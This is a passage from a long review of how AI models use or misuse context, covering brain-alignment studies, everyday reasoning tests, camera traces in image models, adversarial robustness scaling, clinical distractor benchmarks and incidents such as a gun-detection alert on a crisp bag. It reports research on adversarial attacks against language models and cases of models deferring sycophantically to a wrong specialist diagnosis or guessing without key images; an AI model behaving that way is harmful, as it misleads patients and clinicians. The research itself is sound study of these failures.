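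Some earlier results were wrong. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that several influential studies had fitted and tested their regressions on neighbouring sentences from the same passages. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, whatever the person is reading, so a dummy model that encoded only which sentences were close together matched or beat GPT-2 XL on three datasets. When the researchers tested on whole passages left out of the fitting, the dummy model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL kept a smaller but real advantage. Hong and colleagues avoided this flaw by testing on continuous stretches of the podcast.

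Even a sound match between a model's encodings and brain scans may be only weak evidence that the model uses context. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Encodings that depend on the surrounding words did not consistently predict the scans better than encodings that stay the same wherever a word appears. Both Hong and colleagues and Hadidi and colleagues did find an advantage for encodings that use context, so the result depends on the data and the models. But much of a match can evidently come from the general meanings of words.

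A model's match with brain activity might still be a useful sign of competence. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to match brain activity less well while trying to preserve their ability to predict text, and the models' linguistic competence fell compared with that of similar models. Matching brain activity and linguistic competence probably depend on some of the same information, but linguistic competence is a much narrower skill than judging situations.

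### Everyday reasoning in 46 language models

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, made this objection to a study in which models wrote longer reasoning on problems that took people longer to solve. A problem can be hard for people and models for different reasons.

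In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a choice of two endings, then altered the models. In one story, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone answers correctly. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people and models often choose "warmer".

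People answered 71 percent of the questions correctly. In a second group, people who got a question wrong once had about 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters answered 61 percent correctly, and its errors most resembled people's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, but their answers were less like people's.

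To study the mechanism, the researchers changed either the structure or the content of a story. Changing "the painting is north of Ali" to "south of Ali" alters the structure and should change the answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" alters only the content and should leave the answer the same. They then replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with its output for the altered story. They classed a head as content-sensitive if this had more effect when the content had changed, and as abstract if it had more effect when the structure had changed.

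The models contained both content-sensitive and abstract heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made a model's pattern of answers less like people's. Switching off the most abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. This result held across 15 models, but the researchers did not run these tests on all 46. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, which later layers depend on, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model. Removing these heads also lowered accuracy.

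Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people would fail a standard critics often apply to models. Under that standard, sensitivity to irrelevant content proves that a model matches patterns and does not reason. In one set of stories, 79 percent of people said that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1 percent said so about stew. The researchers argue that matching whole situations to familiar patterns suits everyday life, where the particular objects usually matter.

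Their reply works against the claim that pattern matching sets models apart from people, but it is weaker as a defence of the answers. By the usual definition, a model that changes its answer when stew replaces coffee is not robust, and neither is a person who does the same. Some of these "errors" may be sensible, however. A listener who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the stove matters to the story, and people heat stew on stoves more often than coffee. But similar reasoning does not justify every error. People were twice as likely to say that a table gets wet when an empty teapot falls over as when an empty jar does.

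The argument about people also rests on their behaviour alone, because researchers cannot disable parts of a participant's brain to test it. The most accurate models resembled people least, so similarity to people is a poor measure of how well a model uses situational context. GPT-5.2 may avoid the common mistakes because it has more abstract representations or a better stock of patterns, but the researchers could not inspect it to find out.

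### Traces of the camera

Image models learn some cues that people can't see. Cameras and image-processing programs leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the encodings of widely used image models. The probes identified properties such as camera make and the amount of file compression far more often than chance.

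A probe shows only that the information is present, so the team also tested whether it interferes with recognition. They asked models to find a picture of the same thing taken with a different type of camera, such as a digital camera when the first picture came from a smartphone. In one version of the test, the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the first, and in the other they did not. The measure of interference was

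interference = |accuracy with same-camera distractors − accuracy with different-camera distractors|

A model that ignored the camera would score zero.

The researchers trace the problem to the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens. Signs of the camera in an image therefore help a model guess the caption, just as grass helps it guess "cow".

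They tested this explanation by changing the correlation. In one experiment, they compressed ImageNet photographs so that the type of compression matched the label more or less often. As the correlation grew stronger, the trained networks encoded the compression more clearly and relied on it more. Networks trained with strong correlations also recognised ordinary photographs less accurately. In another experiment, they drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs with different degrees of correlation between camera settings and topics. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation showed the most interference and recognised objects least well.

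These experiments varied the data and not the number of parameters, so they do not show whether larger models are less affected by such cues. More training data does not always help. Models trained on the larger version of ImageNet were more sensitive to traces than those trained on the standard version, and the larger version's labels were also more strongly correlated with compression.

A combination of blurring training images, altering their colours and converting some to grey reduced models' sensitivity to traces of compression and other processing by a large factor. Adding a layer trained to hide the type of compression also reduced this sensitivity in finished models, and made their encodings less sensitive to other traces. Removing the traces has a drawback, because they partly explain why some models are good at detecting AI-generated images.

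Anyone who checks the training set can see a photograph's background, and researchers can build tests of worst-group accuracy around it. But they would not think to group photographs by exposure time unless they already suspected a problem.

### Deliberately altered inputs

The strictest test of robustness is an input deliberately altered to cause a mistake without changing the right answer. FAR AI, a research organisation, first reported on the effect of model size in July 2024, in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024). Larger language models tended to resist such alterations better, but the effect was weak and noisy. Chance differences in training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

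The fuller follow-up, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025), covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The team counted only inputs that a model had answered correctly before they were altered, so failures could not simply reflect a lack of ability. On film reviews, the alterations made the smallest Pythia model fail almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

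Other researchers have also found that the benefit of size depends on the task and the type of alteration:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three models that score the quality of answers. The one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.
- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that robustness to misleading examples in the prompt generally grew with capacity across 21 language models. But models that could not do the task well in the first place had almost no robustness, so part of the trend reflects basic ability.
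- In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a robustness score for arithmetic errors planted in a model's reasoning rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those with more than 500 billion parameters. Size made almost no difference to the effect of superfluous steps, which even small models handled well.
- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into unusual tokens. On maths problems, the loss of accuracy shrank from 14.65 to 10.84 percent as models grew, with most of the improvement between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

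For images, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier trend, with the share of successful adversarial alterations falling by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so this trend does not isolate the effect of size.

When language models were trained on altered examples with the correct answers, larger models became robust after fewer examples in both FAR AI studies. In the earlier study, larger models also ended up more robust, and only sufficiently large models became robust to kinds of alteration they had not trained on. But training on each example takes more computing power in a larger model, and in the follow-up, smaller models gained more robustness from the same amount of computing.

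The follow-up also compared what attackers and defenders gain from extra computing power. If both doubled theirs, attackers succeeded more often at every model size tested. Their advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large, specially trained model would take more computing power than defending it.

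## Models and clinicians given the same contextual details

Medicine is a good place to compare models with experts because researchers can give a doctor and a model the same written case and then add the same fact to it. A contextual error is an answer that is plausible in general but wrong for the particular patient because it misses a relevant circumstance. The opposite mistake is to give a circumstance too much weight.

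### One added detail

In June 2026, Nadkarni and Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested for this second mistake in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The answer key lists an upper respiratory infection as the most probable of four diagnoses. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The answer key stays the same, but the trip makes malaria, another of the four options, a lure, meaning a plausible but less probable diagnosis that the added detail brings to mind. In other cases, the detail is an exposure, an occupation or a family history.

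The 47 human participants were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in specialist training, eight medical students and two people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 questions drawn from a set of 21 cases, and half the questions included the added detail. A panel of 20 models and a panel of three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received the same 21 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both panels.

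| | Chose the lure, no detail | Chose the lure, detail added | Correct, no detail | Correct, detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Panel of 20 models | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
| Three leading models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The models did better than the human participants on cases without the contextual detail, so the models did not lack the medical knowledge. Every model chose the lure more often than the average participant when the detail was included, and the models as a group did so in each of the 21 cases.

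The detail also misled people, as the story about Madrid misled the fingerprint examiners. Participants chose the lure after reading the detail in 157 answers. They reported anchoring on it or on another detail of the case in 61 percent of these answers, and ruling out a serious disease in only two. The human average depends heavily on who took part. The 12 family doctors chose the lure 5 percent of the time and the students 42 percent. Participants in the United States chose it three times as often as those in Israel. These groups are small and may differ in other ways, but apart from the two people in other roles, every group chose the lure less often than the leading models did.

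Nadkarni and Omar turned off step-by-step reasoning because some models did not offer it and they wanted the same settings for all. Their results therefore describe models that answer immediately. Reasoning would probably raise the scores but might not close the gap, since in *MemoReason* it raised accuracy on unfamiliar facts without making models less sensitive to them. The participants also answered quickly, giving half of their correct answers within nine seconds when the detail was present.

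### Whether malaria is the wrong answer

The odds formula shows how a detail can make a diagnosis much more likely without making it the most probable one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a common virus is 100,000 times as likely as malaria before we learn of the trip to Nigeria, and that the trip multiplies the odds of malaria by 10,000. The virus is still ten times as likely, but a model that responds to the large multiplier and neglects the starting odds will choose malaria. If the trip instead multiplied the odds by 200,000, malaria would be twice as likely as the virus, and the answer key would be wrong.

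Data on travellers suggest that malaria and a respiratory infection are closer in probability than the answer key implies. GeoSentinel, an international network of travel clinics, reported in 2007 that 21 percent of returned travellers who came to its clinics with a fever had malaria, the most common specific diagnosis. The risk is higher after a trip to Nigeria than after most trips. But this man has a cough, and people with ordinary colds seldom go to a travel clinic, so malaria is probably less common among similar patients in general practice. A respiratory infection may well be the most probable diagnosis, but "malaria" is not a foolish answer.

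The question also leaves out what a doctor should do. Even if the odds of malaria are 1 to 10, a blood test is worthwhile because the disease can kill within days and the test is cheap. A doctor who would test the man today and one who would send him home could both choose "upper respiratory infection" and get the same mark.

Nadkarni and Omar cite the participants' answers as outside support for the answer key, but that support comes from the versions without the detail. With the detail, only 54.6 percent of answers agreed with the key. The detail may have misled the participants who gave other answers, or some of them may have been right to disagree. Whether or not the key is correct, the same sentence shifted the models' answers much more than the clinicians', but how much of that shift counts as error depends on the key.

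A more serious limitation is that the researchers revised or removed every case in which the detail made the lure the most probable diagnosis. A model that ignored all travel histories would never be misled by a lure in this test, but it would be dangerous in a clinic. A fuller test would also include cases in which the detail should change the answer.

### The wider set of cases and the effect of instructions

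The models also answered 79 cases that the clinicians did not see. The published averages for the 21 shared cases and for all 100 imply the results for these others:

| | Chose the lure, no detail | Chose the lure, detail added | Correct, no detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 20, shared cases | 2% | 89% | 90% |
| Panel of 20, other 79 cases | 29% | 50% | 54% |
| Leading models, shared cases | 0% | 59% | 99% |
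| Leading models, other 79 cases | 29% | 48% | 56% |

In the other 79 cases, the detail raised the lure's share by about 20 points for both panels, compared with 87 and 59 points in the shared cases, and the leading models' advantage almost disappeared. Both panels disagreed with the answer key on nearly half of these 79 cases even before the detail was added. The cases may be harder or the key less reliable, and there are no clinician answers to help decide between the two explanations. The main figures come from cases in which the detail had an unusually large effect on models, and its effect on people might also be different in the other 79.

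Nadkarni and Omar then changed the instructions. One version told the models to prioritise base rates, that is, how common each disease is, and another told them to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. Across all 100 cases, the models chose the lure this often:

| | Neutral instruction | Respect base rates | Avoid missing serious diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 20, no detail | 23.1% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
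| Panel of 20, detail added | 57.9% | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| Leading models, no detail | 22.6% | 15.9% | 42.2% |
| Leading models, detail added | 50.7% | 25.6% | 73.5% |

With the instruction about base rates, the effect of the detail fell from 35 to 18 points in the panel of 20 and from 28 to 10 points in the leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct 75 percent of the time with or without the detail. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it by default.

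However, the instruction came close to describing the test. It listed travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as details that should not decide the diagnosis unless they materially changed the probability. As in the goldenrod case, this gave the model part of what it was meant to work out itself, and the clinicians had no such warning. The instruction might also lead a model to dismiss a trip that does change the diagnosis, and a test without such cases cannot detect that error.

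### No clear effect of size

Several companies had more than one model in the study. In the 21 shared cases with the detail added, they chose the lure at these rates:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nano 82.5%, Mini 85.3% | Full model 92.5% |
| Mistral | Small 81.3% | Large 86.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion parameters, 70.2% | 120 billion parameters, 69.8% |
| Qwen3.7 | Plus 95.2% | Max 92.5% |
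| DeepSeek V4 | Flash 94.4% | Pro 90.5% |
| Llama 4 | Scout 97.2% | Maverick 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Flash Lite 95.2% | Pro 76.2% |

The larger model did better in four families and worse in two, while the two GPT-OSS models performed almost equally well. The GPT-OSS pair is the most informative because its parameter counts are public and differ by a factor of six, whereas the other models' names mostly indicate their place in a company's product range.

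Most of these differences are also too small to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested twice, once in each panel, with the same instructions and settings. The published averages imply that it chose the lure about 85 percent of the time in one panel and 67 percent in the other. This 17-point gap is wider than the difference within any family except Gemini's. The difference within the Gemini family shrinks from 19 points to about 10 if the comparison uses only Pro's result from the panel of 20, which also included Flash Lite.

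Newer models did better in the shared cases. GPT-5.5 chose the lure 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The study can't show whether size, data or training methods produced the improvement.

### Answering without the picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested what models do when the decisive information is missing. It used 175 questions from a New England Journal of Medicine collection that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3 percent correctly with the image and still answered 37.7 percent correctly without it, although random guessing would score 20 percent.

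GPT-5 might have been guessing sensibly by choosing common diagnoses, or some of the questions might have been in its training data. To investigate, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20 percent. With the image, it rose to 90.9 percent, as one would expect when the wrong options are easy to rule out. The high score without images therefore depended on the original options, probably through associations between questions and answers that GPT-5 had learned in training.

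When a model lacks the decisive fact, it should say so or ask for it. GPT-4o, an older model, often refused to answer without the image, so it scored only 3.4 percent. If a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that declines to answer because information is missing. Exam questions can also make it hard to notice that information is missing. On a larger set of questions from the medical journal JAMA, removing every image lowered GPT-5's score only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent.

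Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that fitted a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, so it still chose the answer that fitted the new image about half of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so the fall is not a precise measure of reliance on learned associations.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models available in early 2025 on 180 scans and X-rays. Adding the patient's age, sex and main complaint raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6 to 24.0 percent and reduced the share of answers that described findings absent from the image from 81.4 to 67.4 percent. Radiologists use this information too, so the gain is partly desirable. But the models often justified their diagnoses by the symptoms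 without citing anything specific in the image. The study did not test the models on the text alone, so it does not show how much the image contributed once the text was added. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

False context can be especially harmful when it is attributed to an authority. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, published in October 2026, five models did worse on dental cases when the prompt suggested a wrong diagnosis, and worse still when it attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist. With the diagnosis attributed to a specialist, average accuracy was 35.5 percent, and the models reported about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Gemini was the most accurate model when the prompt was neutral, but its accuracy had one of the largest falls. A specialist's opinion is normally good evidence, so it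 is reasonable for a model to give it some weight, but it is dangerous if a model asked for a second opinion repeats the first.

### How far a new fact should move a judgement

The Mount Sinai test records only whether a detail changes the chosen diagnosis. Script concordance tests, which medical schools developed for judgements under uncertainty, measure smaller changes. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a fact. The examinee rates its effect on a scale that typically runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain, there is no single correct answer, and the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. The usual rule is

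credit = panel members who gave that answer ÷ panel members who gave the most common answer

If nine of 15 experts choose +1, four choose 0 and two choose +2, those answers earn 1, 0.44 and 0.22 points, respectively. An examinee who chooses +2 therefore loses most of the credit for overreacting, despite judging the direction correctly.

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes how Liam McCoy and colleagues compiled 750 such questions from ten collections in 2025. The best of the ten models they tested scored 67.8 percent, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents and experts. The models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90 percent of the time. The malaria case shows the same tendency, but here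 a panel's judgement, rather than a single answer key, determines whether a fact is irrelevant.

There is good evidence that these tests measure something doctors learn through practice. In Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues' *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. The specialists' score also shows that experts often disagree. In *ER-Reason* (2025), which used notes from real emergency patients, pairs of physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time, though they usually agreed on which facts mattered more. A model can therefore lose marks for a defensible answer, and it gains marks for sharing any bias that the whole panel holds.

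Other tests from the same period found that models' medical knowledge did not transfer well to unfamiliar problems. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) reports that models including OpenAI's o1 did poorly compared with physicians on questions designed to defeat familiar patterns. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning as before, but some leading models lost more than a third of their accuracy.

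In a prenatal-diagnosis study of newer models, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) found mixed results. For *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, they gave 125 questions from a Chinese qualifying exam to three models, a chief physician and a less experienced attending physician.

| | Chief physician | Attending physician | ChatGPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
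| All 125 questions | 89.6% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| 20 questions about a clinical case | 95.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 47 linked questions about developing cases | 93.6% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

The researchers emphasise the second row and conclude that the models are weak at reasoning that depends on context. But the chief physician beat Grok-4 by only five questions there. An exact version of the paired test the researchers used would give a p-value of at least 0.06, above their threshold of 0.05. The third row also counts against their conclusion, because those questions require the examinee to take in new information as a case develops, and all three models did well on them. Because the study tested only one physician at each level, it mainly shows that an experienced specialist can do much better than a less experienced one.

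A model can also recognise a danger but recommend the wrong response. Medical Economics reports a Mount Sinai study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified the early warning signs and still reassured the patient. It also recommended a doctor's visit in nearly 65 percent of cases where home care would have been enough, so making it more cautious in general would not solve the problem.

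### Where models do better than clinicians

The strongest contrary evidence comes from less artificial questions. In Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues' *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Kenyan nurses described cases like those in their own clinics. Five models from 2025 and a group of 51 Kenyan doctors gave advice on 507 of these cases. Six experienced family physicians rated the advice from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it.

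| | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Leaves out irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of 11 measures, including how well the advice took account of local culture and resources, where OpenAI's o3 scored 4.86 and the doctors 4.33. Critics would expect models to do worst on this measure, because they learned mostly from text written elsewhere.

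The comparison favoured the models in some respects. The doctors wrote by hand, with a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, and longer answers can more easily cover everything. The doctors also wrote as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, whereas the prompt told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, though this is typical of these clinics. The raters often disagreed, and they may have recognised the models' style. In the doctors' favour, the team had already removed 231 of their poor or incomplete answers from the wider collection. Length also does not easily explain the harm scores, since longer advice has more room for dangerous suggestions.

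In April 2026, a study in Science compared OpenAI's o1 with physicians on several kinds of reasoning tasks. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3 percent of 143 difficult published cases and ranked it first in 52 percent, according to epocrates. Harvard Medical School's *AI and the Future of Medicine* reports that o1 also outperformed physicians on decisions using real emergency department data. OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, so current models are much stronger.

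These results conflict with the Mount Sinai study less than they seem to. An unusual detail is often the clue to the diagnosis in difficult published cases, but it is always a distraction in the Mount Sinai cases. A model that gives such details too much weight would therefore do well on the published cases and badly on Mount Sinai's. The emergency data are better evidence about ordinary practice, but Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and patients' behaviour. Someone had also already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Mass General Brigham reports a test in which 21 models did well when they had all the relevant information, but were poor at listing possible diagnoses when some of it was missing.

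Studies of models used in clinics come closer to the question that matters to patients. Handler describes a system in Kenya that reviewed urgent-care visits in the background and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. Results from two clinics in Nigeria were less clear. Health workers there drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after advice from a language model, and on-site physicians examined the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that the workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. Laboratory results did not show a matching benefit. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, found that the advice led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. Detection of these conditions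 did not rise significantly.

A clinician working with a model may not supply the context the model lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's history. Without the predictions, the history improved their judgements most in the cases where it was most valuable. With the predictions, this pattern reversed. The predictions seem to have drawn the radiologists' attention away from the history, which the AI had not used.

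### The proposal that models switch context

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, proposes context switching as a general remedy for contextual errors. A model would adjust its reasoning to the specialty, population, place or available data while in use, without retraining. For example, a model that normally classifies a tumour from microscope images would use laboratory values and notes when the images were missing. Marinka Zitnik, one of the article's senior authors, has argued that medical AI fails because it lacks context, not scale (OncoDaily's *Marinka Zitnik*).

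The proposal makes demands on three things:

- **Data.** Training sets would have to record how care and disease differ between places and groups, with help from local experts.
- **Models.** A model would have to work out which facts matter for the case, combine kinds of data that never appeared together in training, and ask the user for whatever is missing.
- **Evaluation.** Tests would have to use new combinations of circumstances that the model could not have memorised. They would also measure practical results, such as whether patients keep their appointments.

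One of the article's examples is a patient with severe symptoms who has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious advice, a reminder to book an appointment, won't help if the patient lives too far from the clinic, has no transport or can't take time off work. Li and colleagues write that context switching needs no new knowledge, only flexible use of what a model already has. That may be true of medical knowledge, but the patient's record may not mention a lack of transport, so the most useful part of the proposal here is the model's ability to ask for missing details.

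The article is a proposal and contains no experiment. The group has since built related systems, including ATHENA, which chooses treatments using 212 biomedical tools. Zitnik Lab's *Artificial Intelligence for Science and Medicine* does not present ATHENA as a test of context switching.

The Mount Sinai instructions come closest to such a test because they changed the models' answers without retraining, but the direction of the change depended on the user. The instruction about base rates made the models less responsive to the added detail, and the one about serious diseases made them choose the lure more often, regardless of the case. A context-switching model would have to select the approach that suits the patient without being instructed.

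## Errors about situations in security, driving and war, and how to guard against them

A doctor who doubts a model's advice can usually ask the patient another question. In security, driving and war there is often less time, and the person who acts may know only that a machine raised an alarm. When such a system contributes to harm, at least one of four things has usually gone wrong:

- The system misread an object, for example by taking a snack for a gun.
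- It identified the object but missed what the situation made of it.
- The decisive information never reached it.
- People mishandled a correct warning.

### The Kenwood High School alert

On October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating crisps. The school's cameras feed software made by a company called Omnilert, which searches the images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed, and The Baltimore Banner adds details from an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education:

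- **7:04 p.m.** The software flagged Allen, and an alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer looked at the images and cancelled the alert.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, who had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the video, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local precinct.
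- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. According to their account, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said "It's the Omnilert" when the search found nothing.

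The incident began when Omnilert's software misread an object. Omnilert's staff, who check alerts before passing them on, also missed the error, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The company blamed the way light fell on the crisp bag. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If so, the software was using a kind of context, much as a viewer of Karpathy's photograph uses the man's pose to identify the scale. But it seems not to have considered the setting, since teenagers leaving football practice hold snacks at hip height far more often than guns.

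The error led to an armed stop because of how the school handled the cancellation, which was correct. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The district says that principals receive these alerts only for awareness, but nothing stopped one from acting on a cancelled alert. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved (WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

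### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The district's update says that Omnilert uses more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. Even a very low error rate produces many false alerts on that scale. Suppose that each camera produces one false alert per 1,000 school days, that two guns a year come into view, and that the software detects 90 percent of them (all three figures are invented). Then

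share of alerts that are real = s × G ÷ (s × G + f × C × D)

where s is the share of guns detected, G the number of guns in view per year, f the false alerts per camera per day, C the number of cameras and D the number of school days. With 7,000 cameras and 180 days, the district gets 1,260 false alerts a year and 1.8 real ones.

| Change to the system | False alerts per year | Real alerts per year | Share that are real |
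|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 | 1.8 | 0.14% |
| Software detects every gun | 1,260 | 2 | 0.16% |
| Reviewers remove 96 percent of false alerts and no real ones | 50 | 1.8 | 3.4% |
| Software makes one-hundredth as many false alerts | 12.6 | 1.8 | 12.5% |
| One false alert per 700,000 camera-days | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Better detection of guns hardly changes the share, because there are so few guns to detect.

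The real figures follow the same pattern. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1 percent required someone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required notifying the police. The students allege that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives, which goes further than the inspector general did. Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look.

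The students also allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Such a score depends on how common guns were in the images used to set it. If half of those images showed guns, a score of 90 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 9. Starting from the schoolyard odds of 1 to 100,000 used earlier, that score would raise the odds of a gun to about 1 to 11,000.

Other products have had similar trouble. In a 30-day trial in New York subway stations, Evolv's scanners found 12 knives and no guns and raised 118 false alarms, according to Gizmodo. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more weapons, and misses can be fatal. In January 2025, Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun in a shooting that killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville.

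### When the object is right and the situation is wrong

In August 2022, the journalist Kashmir Hill described a father in San Francisco whose toddler had painful genital swelling. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the father's phone copied them to Google's servers, where Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse. The company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and also objected to an older family video.

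The software correctly identified that the pictures showed a naked child. It missed their medical purpose, but that purpose may not have been visible in them. The nurse's request was not in the pictures, so the error was at first partly due to missing information. Google upheld its decision even after the father explained the purpose in his appeal, and better image recognition would not have changed that.

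The first failures of Waymo's driverless cars around school buses are a clearer example of a missed situation. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children board or leave. In late 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars were designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software in some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and the cars moved on.

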